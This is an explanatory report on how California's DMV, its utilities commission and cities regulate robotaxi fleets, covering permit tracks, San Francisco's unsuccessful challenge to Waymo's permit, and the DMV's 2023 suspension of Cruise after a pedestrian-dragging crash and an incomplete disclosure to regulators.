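# City and state leverage over robotaxi fleets and other deployed AI systems

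## Who may permit a driverless taxi: federal, state and city powers

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. The company that runs the fleet, called the operator, needs permission from public bodies before it can run the cars on public streets and sell rides, and those bodies can later narrow or withdraw that permission. This gives them leverage, meaning the ability to change what an operator does through legal power or pressure. In the United States, the states hold most of the legal power, the federal government holds some, and the cities where the cars drive hold little. The largest American operator is Waymo, a sister company of Google. In May 2026, its service area passed 1,400 square miles across 11 cities, and its fleet had roughly 3,000 cars, according to the news site Electrek (2026).

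### How a fleet works

Each car carries cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and an onboard computer turns their signals into steering and braking. Regulators call this combination of hardware and software an automated driving system. It works only within its operational design domain, which is the set of places, road types, speeds, weather and hours the operator designed it for. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rules, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require operators to certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside that domain. So if a regulator wants the fleet off a certain kind of road, the operator can comply by changing software, without retraining thousands of drivers.

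Cars of one type run essentially the same software. If it mishandles a fire hose on one street, it may do so everywhere, and a correction can also go out to the whole fleet. Governments therefore license the company. An operator that loses its permit must stop running all its cars in the state on the same day, whereas a taxi driver's licence covers only that driver.

The cars still depend on people. When a car cannot resolve a situation, it requests remote assistance. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* separately defines a remote assistant, who gives the car information, advice or a new goal, and a remote driver, who steers and brakes remotely in real time. If a trip cannot continue, the car is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop, although the stopped car may block a fire engine. Between shifts the fleet returns to depots, where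 staff charge, clean and repair the cars. Depots need land, a large electricity supply and usually a building permit, so even a company whose product is mostly software needs things that a city controls.

### What each level of government controls

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, sets safety standards for new cars and oversees recalls of defective ones. Manufacturers certify their own compliance, so NHTSA does not approve cars before sale. It also does not license robotaxi services. The law firm Covington notes that NHTSA has for nearly a decade encouraged developers of automated cars to submit safety self-assessments, but these are voluntary and the agency neither approves them nor comments on them. A manufacturer needs NHTSA's permission mainly when a car's design departs from a federal standard and requires an exemption.

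States license drivers, register vehicles and write traffic law. When software does the driving, a state's power over drivers becomes a power over whether and where a fleet may operate. Cities run the streets and the police and fire services that respond when something goes wrong with the cars, and many regulate taxis. In San Diego, a local transit agency regulates taxicabs but has no say over the robotaxis that compete with them.

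Whether a city or state can add its own rules depends on preemption, the rule by which a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. In express preemption, the higher legislature writes the displacement into its statute. Under the federal vehicle safety statute, for example, where a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state or city may keep its own standard for that aspect only if the two are identical. In implied preemption, a court infers the displacement. It may do so because nobody could obey both laws, because the lower law obstructs the purpose of the higher one, or because the higher government has regulated the subject so fully that it has left no room for other rules. In 2000 the US Supreme Court relied on obstruction when it ruled against an injured driver who had sued Honda for leaving out an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately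 let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a ruling for the driver would have taken that choice away.

It is unsettled how far federal preemption reaches into robotaxi permits. A limit on where and when a fleet may run looks like traffic and licensing law, which states have always made, while a requirement that the car carry a particular device looks much more like a federal vehicle standard. Covington says two such requirements in California's 2026 rules may be open to federal preemption, a two-way voice link for emergency crews and a visible sign that the automated system is engaged. Bills in Congress would settle more of this with express preemption clauses.

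Cities face the same problem with their states. Their usual defence is home rule, the power under a state's constitution or statutes to govern local affairs without asking the legislature each time. But a state legislature can generally override a city on matters of statewide concern, and Texas has done so for driverless cars. California's constitution also bars cities from regulating matters that the legislature has given to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates electricity, gas and companies that carry passengers for hire.

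### California's first track: driving

California splits the permission in two. The DMV decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the CPUC decides whether a company may carry passengers in it and charge them. The current DMV rules date from 28 April 2026. For cars and other vehicles under 10,001 pounds, the DMV's track has three steps:

1. **Testing with a driver.** An employee sits in the driver's seat, ready to take over. Members of the public may ride along, but only free of charge.
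2. **Driverless testing.** The operator must first have driven 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a test driver aboard. It must also give local authorities written notice of the roads, start date, hours and number of cars. The city receives this notice, but its consent is not a condition.
3. **Deployment.** This is the permit for driverless operation beyond testing. It takes another 50,000 miles, now with nobody in the driver's seat.

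An operator needs 100,000 test miles in total. Heavy trucks need one million, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

The mileage requirement is fairly easy to meet. Twenty cars that each cover 100 miles a day would finish one 50,000-mile step in 25 days. The mileage also cannot prove much about the worst outcomes. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles of driving, so almost any driver would be expected to cover 100,000 miles without a fatality. The safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk, is more demanding. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review it. To grant a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that there is no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury",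 and Covington observes that the rules do not define unreasonable risk. In practice the decision rests on the judgement of the DMV's staff.

An operator needs fresh approval to enter a new area, use a new type of road, raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, add a vehicle model or change its operating hours. The rules require an updated safety case and 25,000 test miles for such an application.

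### The second track: passengers and fares

Every robotaxi company in California needs a charter-party carrier permit from the CPUC, the same type that a limousine company holds, and a place in one of four programmes. The commission opened two "pilot" programmes for free rides in 2018 and two "deployment" programmes for paid rides in 2020, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. The application guide, the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Drivered and Driverless Pilot and Phase I Deployment Programs* (2024), matches them to DMV permits as follows.

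| Safety driver in the car | Fares | DMV permit | CPUC programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Testing with a driver | Drivered Pilot |
| No | No | Driverless testing | Driverless Pilot |
| Yes | Yes | Deployment | Drivered Deployment |
| No | Yes | Deployment | Driverless Deployment |

Only the bottom row describes a robotaxi service in the strict sense. Before joining any programme, a company must have run a representative car on California roads for at least 30 days under the matching DMV permit. For driverless service, it must also file a passenger safety plan explaining how riders find the right car, how they reach a person, and what happens if a hostile stranger blocks the way. The commissioners vote on a company's first application for driverless deployment, and staff usually handle later changes.

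A company can hold different permissions for the same streets. Until August 2023 Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, could charge for driverless rides only in parts of San Francisco and only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., but could give free driverless rides throughout the city at any hour, according to *CPUC Approves Full Use of Driverless Robocabs in San Francisco*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Tesla, a more current example, calls its Bay Area service "Robotaxi" but has a person in the driver's seat, and in March 2026 a CPUC official, Pat Tsen, said that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service". Electrek reports that Tesla operates under the limousine-type permit alone, so it does not have to make the quarterly filings required of Waymo.

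Because CPUC approval follows DMV approval, the CPUC can delay an expansion that the DMV has already cleared. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a staff letter to the company, gives the dates. The DMV approved Waymo's expansion into Los Angeles on 11 January 2024, and CPUC staff approved it on 1 March. For San José the gap was two months. The DMV approved a much larger expansion across Northern and Southern California on 21 November 2025, but the CPUC did not approve it until 14 August 2026, nearly nine months later. Waymo took two of those months to apply. Staff then asked for more detail on how the company prevents unaccompanied children from riding and helps riders during large disruptions.

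CPUC staff could check the passenger safety plan and little else, so the delay was not a second safety review. San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled cars might block its trolley tracks and that cities deserved a say. Staff replied that the DMV was responsible for road safety and that local control belonged in a separate rulemaking.

### Taking permission away

Suspension halts a service until the operator corrects its faults. Revocation ends the permit. Restriction leaves the permit in force but limits where or how the fleet may run: fewer cars, a smaller area, shorter hours, or a person back in the vehicle. The DMV used a restriction when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Under Article 3.8, the DMV must lift any of the three, including a revocation, once it is satisfied that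 the operator has dealt with the deficiencies.

How quickly the DMV can act against an operator depends on the ground. For most violations it must give 30 days' written notice. If the operator asks for a hearing within ten days and the DMV has not decided by the date its order takes effect, the order must wait for the decision, so delay favours the operator. The DMV can act at once if an operator has misrepresented safety information or if the cars pose an "imminent hazard", which means that severe injury is substantially likely before an investigation could finish. The operator then has five days to ask for a hearing, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the order stays in force meanwhile and costs the operator money every day. In either case, the DMV's director or one of its own officers or employees hears the appeal.

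An open NHTSA recall of the automated driving system is another ground for immediate suspension, though the suspension covers only the recalled cars. NHTSA has no robotaxi permit to withdraw, but a federal finding of a defect can give a state grounds to stop the cars.

A DMV suspension or revocation also stops an operator from charging fares, because it automatically suspends the operator's CPUC authorization, as Baker (2026) explains in *Track 1A Decision*. The process for restoring that authorization was never clear. Baker, a CPUC commissioner, proposed in September 2026 that staff could restore it once the operator had shown that the DMV permit was back and the underlying fault resolved. The commission seems to have adopted the proposal, perhaps with changes. An AI-written Chinese article, 驾驶美学 (2026), *加州机场放开自动驾驶接送，第一次坐要注意啥？*, reports a unanimous vote on 3 December on the proposal's airport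 provisions. The CPUC is slow to punish operators when it acts on its own. In a court case over Waymo's permit, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, the standard for denying or revoking a passenger permit was "repeated or egregious violations" of the vehicle code, and the court found neither.

### Permission, information and property

The power to grant permits is the strongest source of leverage, because a body that grants a permit can attach conditions and enforce them by order, but no city in California has this power over driverless taxis.

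More public bodies can collect information about robotaxis than can permit them. Police can record traffic violations, fire crews can log when robotaxis block their engines, and regulators can demand crash and breakdown reports. Since July 2026, a California officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to send the operator a notice of noncompliance, which Covington says the operator must answer within 72 hours. These records and notices don't stop a car directly. They have an effect when they reach a body that controls the operator's permit, or when they embarrass the operator into making a change.

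A public body can use its ownership of a place to veto driverless taxi service there. An operator needs a California airport's consent before it can run paid driverless service at that airport. San Francisco can therefore refuse such service at its city-owned airport, a power it lacks on its streets. Ownership of depot land and kerb space can give a public body similar power, although an operator can often find a depot elsewhere.

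Bodies without these powers can still lobby those that have them. Local officials and ride-hail workers urged the CPUC to hand regulation to local leaders, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*. Transport officials in San Diego renewed the demand after the freeway ban, Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*.

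To judge how much leverage a city or state had in a particular dispute, one needs to know:

- Who could actually stop or limit the cars, and who could only ask?
- On what legal ground?
- How fast could the order take effect?
- What appeal did the operator have, and did the cars keep running while it was pending?
- What did the operator then change: its software, its staffing, its service map, or nothing?

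## San Francisco against the state utilities commission, and the push for local control

From 2023 to early 2025, San Francisco tried to slow the deployment of robotaxis, which it had no power to forbid. City agencies gathered evidence, filed objections with the CPUC and then sued the commission. They lost the commission vote, the request for a rehearing and the lawsuit, but during this period the commission did start to require more data from operators.

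### What the fire department wrote down

By 8 August 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department had 55 written reports of driverless cars interfering with its crews or equipment, according to Mission Local (2023), a local news site that published them. The count was 39 in late June (SFist, 2023). Firefighters wrote the reports on a form for "Unusual Occurrences" until June, when the department renamed them "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" reports. According to one Mission Local article, the 55 reports covered "the past year and change", but the city's 7 August presentation to the commission, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023), gives a figure of about 50 for 2023 alone.

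Firefighters could not move the driverless cars themselves, so the length of a blockage depended on how fast the company's staff reacted. On 22 January a Cruise car kept advancing on crews and hoses at a fire on Hayes Street until a firefighter smashed its window. On 5 June a Waymo car blocked a fire engine inside its station for more than two minutes during an urgent call, while a "flustered" Waymo employee tried to override the car remotely. Two days later a driverless car blocked the same engine for over eight minutes. In late July a crew put a traffic cone on the bonnet of a Cruise car that had driven too close to their truck. Cruise asked them to remove it so that staff could move the car remotely, but a firefighter refused until someone came in person.

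The log is limited as evidence. It includes only incidents that crews noticed and wrote up, gives only their side, and has no mileage figures to compare the incidents with. Most of the reports date from the spring of 2023 or later, which could be because there were more cars, the cars drove worse, or firefighters had got into the habit of reporting. The operators had better records, but they did not disclose how often their cars impeded emergency crews.

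Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023) reports that at the 7 August hearing, Cruise disclosed 177 retrievals of stalled cars between January and 18 July, nearly one a day. Waymo disclosed 58 for the first half of the year, about one every three days. Neither figure came with mileage, so they don't show which company's cars were more reliable, but they suggest that the fire department saw only a small part of the stalling.

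Cruise insisted that its car had behaved properly near a mass shooting in the Mission District in June, but in a video from the scene, someone shouts that it was blocking emergency vehicles. Waymo told the commission that cities could deal with traffic disruption through ordinary enforcement. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told investors in July that San Francisco had room for "several thousand" of the company's cars, perhaps ten times the number then in service. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, objected to the work the cars created for her department, saying "it is not our job to babysit their vehicles."

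### The vote of 10 August 2023

The commission approved both companies' applications three to one, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). The fifth commissioner was absent. John Reynolds, one of the four who voted, had been Cruise's managing counsel until 2021 and declined to recuse himself.

News coverage often treated the vote as the moment when San Francisco opened to driverless cars, but they were already there. The two resolutions changed who could charge, and when:

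| Service in San Francisco | Before the vote | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, no driver, free | Whole city, all hours | Unchanged |
| Waymo, safety driver, paid | Whole city, all hours | Unchanged |
| Waymo, no driver, paid | Not allowed | Whole city, all hours |
| Cruise, no driver, free | Whole city, all hours | Unchanged |
| Cruise, no driver, paid | Parts of the city, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Whole city, all hours |

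The vote gave companies a financial reason to add cars, though it did not itself add any. A car could now earn fares all day instead of giving free rides, which mostly cost the company money. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs the city's streets and transit, had warned in May that fleets would grow without further say from the city or the public.

San Francisco had asked the CPUC to keep paid driverless cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, to let fleets grow only in fixed steps, and to publish new measures of readiness for 30 days before each expansion. The CPUC refused in *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which granted Waymo's permit. It would not shrink Waymo's service area or cap its fleet because the DMV, which was responsible for road safety, had already approved the cars for all of San Francisco at all hours.

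Staff did not even accept the city's filing as a protest. Under the commission's rules a protest against this kind of application, called an advice letter, may not rest on policy objections or reopen an earlier order. The earlier order here was the Deployment Decision of 2020, which created the paid programmes and set no level of past performance that an applicant had to reach. Waymo's papers were complete, and on those terms the answer was close to automatic. (Waymo also had 38 letters of support, many from disability groups and one from a toy charity linked to the firefighters' union.)

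The commission called the blocking of emergency crews a public safety hazard, but it described the city's reports as "anecdotes" and not a "sufficiently robust set of facts" to change the outcome. This was hard on San Francisco, which had asked the commission to make operators report unplanned stops. The commission itself conceded that its existing reporting rules might be inadequate. The operators held the more systematic data, but they had marked much of what they filed as confidential and did not have to count these events. Baker notes that the commission adopted new reporting requirements in November 2024, fifteen months after it approved the permits.

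Los Angeles went further than San Francisco and asked the commission to declare that cities could issue their own permits to manage how many cars ran and where. The commission replied that the legislature had given it authority over passenger carriers and that it would not delegate that authority "through its rulemaking or otherwise". It added that cities could still enforce traffic law, which the Los Angeles Times (2023) also noted. That power was of little use at the time, because the procedure for police to notify an operator of a driverless car's violation was still three years away.

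### The two collisions behind the crash rate

San Francisco also tried to use statistics to show that the cars were dangerous. City departments estimated that Waymo cars were in injury collisions at about 1.3 times the national rate for human drivers, according to Consumer Watchdog (2023), a campaign group that opposed the permits.

The commission criticized the estimate in its resolution. The data covered six months and about 1.9 million miles, and the rate seemed to rest on two collisions, both with a test driver in the car. In one, a car rear-ended a Waymo waiting at a red arrow, then drove off. In the other, by Waymo's account, nothing touched the Waymo. A driver who had swerved around it later claimed to have been hurt in contact with a pickup truck. The city had scaled the figure up to 100 million miles and compared it with a national average that mixes rural roads and motorways with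 city streets.

The statistical objection is sound. Two collisions in 1.9 million miles come to about 105 per 100 million, but a standard 95% interval around such a small count runs from roughly 13 to 380. That range includes rates much lower than a human driver's and rates several times higher. The commission's point about fault is less decisive. A car that brakes or stops in odd places can be hit from behind more often, and a rule that counts only collisions the robotaxi "caused" would miss this. But the city needed evidence of that pattern, and neither of its two cases showed it.

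### From the stay motion to the Court of Appeal

On 16 August the City and County of San Francisco asked the commission to stay its approval of Waymo, which would suspend the approval while a challenge proceeded, and it filed a similar motion on Cruise. The commission weighs four factors when deciding on a stay. The first is whether the applicant will suffer serious harm without one, and a strong showing on one factor lowers the bar on the others. The city's harm came from driverless cars being on the street, but the resolutions concerned fares, so the same cars could have kept giving free rides even if the commission had granted both stays. The city could therefore argue only about the extra cars that fares would bring.

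The city also applied for a rehearing, which California law requires before anyone can challenge a CPUC decision in court. In its Cruise application, the city told the commission that the case for a stay had grown stronger because a Cruise car had failed to yield to a fire truck on 17 August. None of this halted the service. In November the commission modified the Waymo resolution but left the permit in force. By then the DMV had suspended Cruise over an October crash, so the lawsuit that reached judgment was only about Waymo.

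The city filed that suit in December 2023 as a petition for a writ of mandate, which asks a court to order a public body to undo or reconsider a decision. Wessling (2024) noted in *San Francisco files lawsuit to pump brakes on robotaxis* that the suit put Waymo's final permit in the city at risk. The city mainly argued that the commission had applied the minimum requirements of 2020 without asking whether they were still enough, given what had happened on the streets since. At the November 2024 hearing, its lawyers argued that "there are no guardrails" (Atkins, 2024, *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval*).

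The Court of Appeal ruled for the commission on 14 January 2025, in *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission*. The outcome depended largely on the standard of review, which is how closely a court examines another body's decision. Because California's constitution created the commission, courts defer to it more than to an ordinary state agency and give its findings a "strong presumption" of correctness. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* reports that the court would reverse the commission only if "no reasonable person could reach the conclusions it did."

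Under that test the city's arguments failed in turn:

- **The wrong kind of safety.** The city said that the commission had looked after passengers and neglected everyone else on the street. The court held that the commission could divide the work this way, because the DMV had its own duty to judge road safety, had carried it out, and had knowledge that "far eclipse[d]" the commission's.
- **The wrong procedure.** The city said that so controversial a permit needed more than an advice letter. The court said that the city faced an "uphill battle" here, since the commission may design its own procedures and its 2020 decision had chosen this one.
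- **Too little evidence.** The city disputed the finding that Waymo had a "good safety record" and pointed to traffic violations. The court found few incidents with driverless Waymo cars and minor ones at that, and it treated the violations as isolated.

The justices also rejected the crash rate. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo’s San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court’s Safety Nod* (2025) reports that they faulted what they called an "extrapolated number" for much the same reasons as the commission had, because it relied on too little data and didn't account for the kind of road.

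### Did the city lose on law or on evidence?

San Francisco lost on both the evidence and the law, but the law hurt its case more. The commission's 2020 rules set no crash threshold that Waymo could fail and left road safety to the DMV, so even an excellent crash study would have been an argument to make to the DMV. The court would have asked only whether a reasonable commission could follow its own rules, which it plainly could.

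Even if the court had reviewed all the evidence afresh, without deferring to the commission, the crash rate would still have been worthless. The fire reports might have carried more weight, because the commission itself accepted that such incidents were hazards. But the case against Waymo in particular was weak. San Francisco had admitted in its protest that most of the traffic blockages it had documented did not involve Waymo, and that it could not tell whether Waymo's cars drove better or just drove less. Much of the city's evidence was about Cruise, which no longer had a service to restrict.

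The city's best time to challenge the terms was probably 2020, when the commission's Deployment Decision set out what an applicant would have to prove. City agencies did contest it before the commission, as shown by the SFMTA's *Application for Rehearing of Decision 20-11-046*, filed jointly with the county's transport authority. According to Perkins Coie, the court held it against the city that no party had challenged the decision, presumably meaning that nobody had taken it to court. Few people outside the agencies would have cared then about the terms of a paid driverless programme, which is one reason such terms tend to favour applicants.

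### The local-control bill and the "patchwork" argument

While the suit was pending, other local governments also struggled to influence the commission. Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, wrote to the commission in November 2023 that cities like hers had had "little to no input", according to Smart Cities Dive. In San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, officials believed they had 120 days to discuss Waymo's planned expansion with the company. The commission's staff approved it after 11 days, and County Supervisor David Canepa told the San Mateo Daily Journal that this left him "confused and a bit suspicious". Several objectors asked the full commission to overrule its staff, but the commission upheld the approval in June 2024.

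The alternative was to change state law. Dave Cortese, a state senator from San José, introduced Senate Bill 915, which would have let cities and counties regulate robotaxis by ordinance. San Mateo County's supervisors endorsed it. The bill failed in 2024, and Cortese said he would try again the following year, Government Technology reported. In late 2026, local officials were still asking for the power the bill would have given them.

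The industry's main objection was that companies might have to follow different rules in adjacent cities. Jeff Farrah, who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, made this argument against the bill. Waymo repeated it in February 2026, reminding the commission that the 2020 decision had already denied cities a veto that would create a "patchwork" of local regulation. The worry is reasonable, because the Bay Area has many small cities and an ordinary taxi trip can cross several of them. If each city could cap fleets or refuse them entirely, one suburb could split a regional service in two.

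Cities reply that they have to manage things neither state agency considers, such as how many cars a district can absorb and where the cars pick people up. Los Angeles made this point in 2023. San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System added in 2026 that local bodies already regulate taxis, which compete for the same passengers.

The industry's patchwork argument is strong against local vetoes and local vehicle standards, but fairly weak against local limits on particular places and times. If two neighbouring cities required different sensors or braking behaviour, an operator would need different cars, which would be a serious burden. A rule that keeps cars away from one street during the school run is far easier to follow, and operators already enforce such limits in software, as Cruise did with its separate maps for paid and free rides.

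A better argument for keeping cities out is that they have mixed motives. MTS's protest cited harm to the taxi trade alongside blocked trolley tracks, and its taxicab committee asked the commission to refuse Waymo's expansion largely to protect drivers' jobs. Protecting the taxi trade may be a good reason, but it has nothing to do with safety, and a city that could withhold permits could act on it while citing safety. The safety evidence has also changed since 2023. *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a July 2026 finding by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting crashes of the sort people normally report to the police. If that holds up, a city that delays the cars may have more crashes as a result. The finding doesn't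 address the fire department's complaint, which was mostly about cars that stopped in the way without hitting anything.

### What the commission decided in 2026

These disputes now take place in a rulemaking that the CPUC (2025) opened in August 2025 to write broader policy for driverless passenger service. Two decisions in 2026 show how much the cities have achieved.

In August, CPUC staff approved Waymo's expansion, which included Sacramento and San Diego. MTS had protested, as authorized by a board resolution, and received the same answer San Francisco had three years earlier. The staff letter lists six permitted grounds for a protest, most of them about legal or factual errors in the application. Staff found that MTS was trying to reopen the 2020 decision and cited the 2023 resolutions as having dealt with the same arguments.

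*California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026), an article on a small technology site, reports that the commission voted 5–0 for the airport provisions of the other decision, which Baker drafted. If the commission adopted the rest of the draft unchanged, cities gained some information. Two programmes, one for free driverless rides and one for paid rides with a safety driver, had not required companies to publish their operating limits through the commission. Companies in both would have to disclose a map, a list of cities, and the hours, road types, weather and speeds in which their cars run, and update this information within one business day after the DMV approves a change. Tesla had objected that such details were trade secrets.

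The draft granted none of the cities' requests on control. The SFMTA wanted the commissioners, not staff, to decide when a suspended driverless service could resume, and unions wanted to require local agencies' approval as well. Baker left the decision with staff, who may refer hard cases to the commissioners. Los Angeles wanted operators adding a new type of road, such as freeways, to complete another 30 days of driving before carrying passengers there. Baker declined, reasoning that an established operator already had the experience. Two months later, the DMV barred Waymo from freeways.

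The commission still has to decide whether driverless cars may carry unaccompanied children. Its 2020 decision forbids this, and unions have filed a complaint alleging that Waymo breaks the rule, according to the Daily Journal. Such a complaint may be a better tool than a protest because it alleges a violation of an existing condition, so the commission can't dismiss it as an attempt to reopen settled policy.

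San Diego's renewed call for local control in November 2026 also followed an incident at a trolley station, Murga reports. It is unclear where San Diego officials can take the request. Commission staff had pointed MTS to the rulemaking, but the commission has said since 2023 that it will not hand over its authority. Unless the commissioners change their minds, the legislature would have to grant that power.

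## The suspension of Cruise in October 2023

While San Francisco was still contesting the CPUC's vote of August 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. The DMV objected to what a Cruise car had done after hitting a pedestrian and to what Cruise had told officials the next day. Cruise never ran a driverless service again, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

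### The request to halve the fleet

The DMV had already acted against Cruise once that summer. On 17 August, a week after the CPUC vote, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck at a San Francisco intersection. An ambulance took the passenger to hospital with what Cruise called "non-severe injuries". According to Tech Brew (2023), Cruise said that buildings at the corner had blocked the view of approaching vehicles. The next day the DMV got Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

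The DMV said it had "requested" that Cruise halve its fleet until the DMV finished investigating and Cruise took corrective action, according to a statement quoted in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*. Transport Topics' *Cruise to Cut San Francisco Fleet in Half After Crashes* also reports that the DMV asked and Cruise agreed. Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023) wrongly described the request as an order and its headline attributed it to the city, which had no power to order the cut.

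A formal restriction, like the one the DMV placed on Waymo's freeway driving in 2026, needs a legal ground and gives the operator a right to a hearing. The DMV needed no legal ground to ask Cruise to cap its fleet. Cruise was free to refuse, but it had good reason to agree because the DMV could have responded to a refusal with an order. The DMV got the cap in a day without having to prove anything, eight days after the CPUC had declined to impose one. But a request produces no findings for outsiders to read or challenge.

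By early October Cruise wanted to expand again, and the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, was due at the company's offices on 3 October to discuss the expansion. That detail comes from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) published the following January.

### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a pedestrian was crossing against the signal at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at nearly 22 mph without braking and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it reached her, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then moved forward about 20 feet with her underneath. Its top speed during this movement was 7 mph according to the DMV and 7.7 mph according to Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired.

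Exponent's analysis, which Cruise published with the lawyers' findings, traces the second movement to the software's error about where the car had hit her. Just before the impact, the car's lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, so it registered a side collision. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but it was supposed to pull over after a side collision. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so it drove on to find a place to stop. The software never recognised that a person was underneath, and the car halted only because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault.

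Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But an alert driver would have known that something had happened and looked before driving on. The case against Cruise's software therefore rests on the last 20 feet the car drove, which Cruise's engineers described as an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition, or stable stop.

### What the DMV saw, and when

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives the department's version. On 3 October, its staff and the California Highway Patrol met Cruise to discuss the crash. Cruise showed them video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from "another government agency". It asked Cruise for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October.

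The DMV did not name the agency, but San Francisco's departments are obvious candidates. By Cruise's account, its employees showed a 45-second video from nine cameras to the SFMTA, the police and the fire department at 3:30 p.m. on 3 October. The video played properly, and the officials had Cruise replay it as many as half a dozen times. One asked whether they were really seeing the car move with the woman underneath. NHTSA also had a copy that day, so the tip may have come from there. If it came from the city, that tip did more to stop Cruise's cars than all of San Francisco's filings at the CPUC.

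On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise in writing for footage from all nine cameras, starting a minute before the impact. Three days later Cruise presented a nine-minute video from six cameras. The video left out the low front views, which showed the impact and the dragging most clearly. The officials said it differed from what they had seen before and insisted on the nine-camera version, which Cruise uploaded the same day. At another meeting on 16 October, they accused Cruise of misleading them. A Highway Patrol official told Cruise that it had an "affirmative duty" to volunteer such facts.

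### The order of 24 October

The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on two legal grounds. The first was that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation", because they might be unable to respond properly after hitting a pedestrian. The second was that Cruise had "misrepresented" safety information by failing to mention the second movement on 3 October. The department reasoned that this omission was itself a danger to the public, because it prevented a timely and effective evaluation of the cars.

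This is a broad reading of "misrepresented", but I can see why a regulator would want it. The car's cameras held the best record of the crash, and Cruise controlled the recording. If a company could leave out the worst part until somebody asked about it, the DMV would have to guess what to ask.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing in a separate order, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Without that order, Cruise could have kept running empty cars or giving free rides on the same streets. Testing with a safety driver remained legal.

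Both suspensions took effect immediately, and police could impound any car that Cruise ran under the suspended deployment permit. Cruise had the usual five days to request a hearing, but a hearing would not put the order on hold. The suspensions had no end date. Before considering reinstatement, the DMV wanted, among other things, an analysis of the cause, evidence that Cruise had tested its changes, everything it had given NHTSA, and a detailed explanation of why it had not shared complete data at the start.

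The CPUC suspended Cruise's authority to carry passengers the same day. KQED reported that the suspension covered free rides as well as paid ones. The city attorney, David Chiu, said the DMV's action "vindicates" the city's warnings.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permit and sent the company a form to request reinstatement. News reports often say that California revoked the permit, as Fortune (2024) did. The distinction matters for judging who closed the company, because the DMV stopped the cars but let Cruise apply to resume operating.

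### Cruise's account and its lawyers' findings

On the morning of the suspension, Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, phoned Gordon in what Vogt later called a "Hail Mary". He argued that a human driver had caused the accident and insisted that Cruise had shown the full video. Gordon replied that the officials at the meeting did not remember seeing it. Vogt then wrote in a blog post that Cruise had "proactively shared information" with regulators, "including the full video".

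Cruise and General Motors hired Quinn Emanuel the next day. The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, and the findings that Cruise released were unflattering:

- More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company met the DMV on 3 October.
- Cruise planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", then answer whatever questions came up.
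- The internet connection faltered, nobody from the DMV asked about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise raised it.
- That morning the head of government affairs had emailed Gordon a summary of the crash that left the dragging out.
- One interviewee recalled hearing that a colleague who had been in the meeting said "we dodged a bullet".

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a fixation on correcting news stories that had left out the Nissan. But it found no proof that anyone intended to deceive officials. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the whole video the same day and showed it to the city, which Cruise would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to keep a secret from the DMV. OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that Cruise accepted the conclusions.

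The finding deserves some caution. The firm was working for Cruise and its parent, and it interviewed no regulators. A forensic check of the presenter's computer could not establish which video the DMV had seen, and one Cruise employee at the meeting agreed with the DMV that the full video was not shown.

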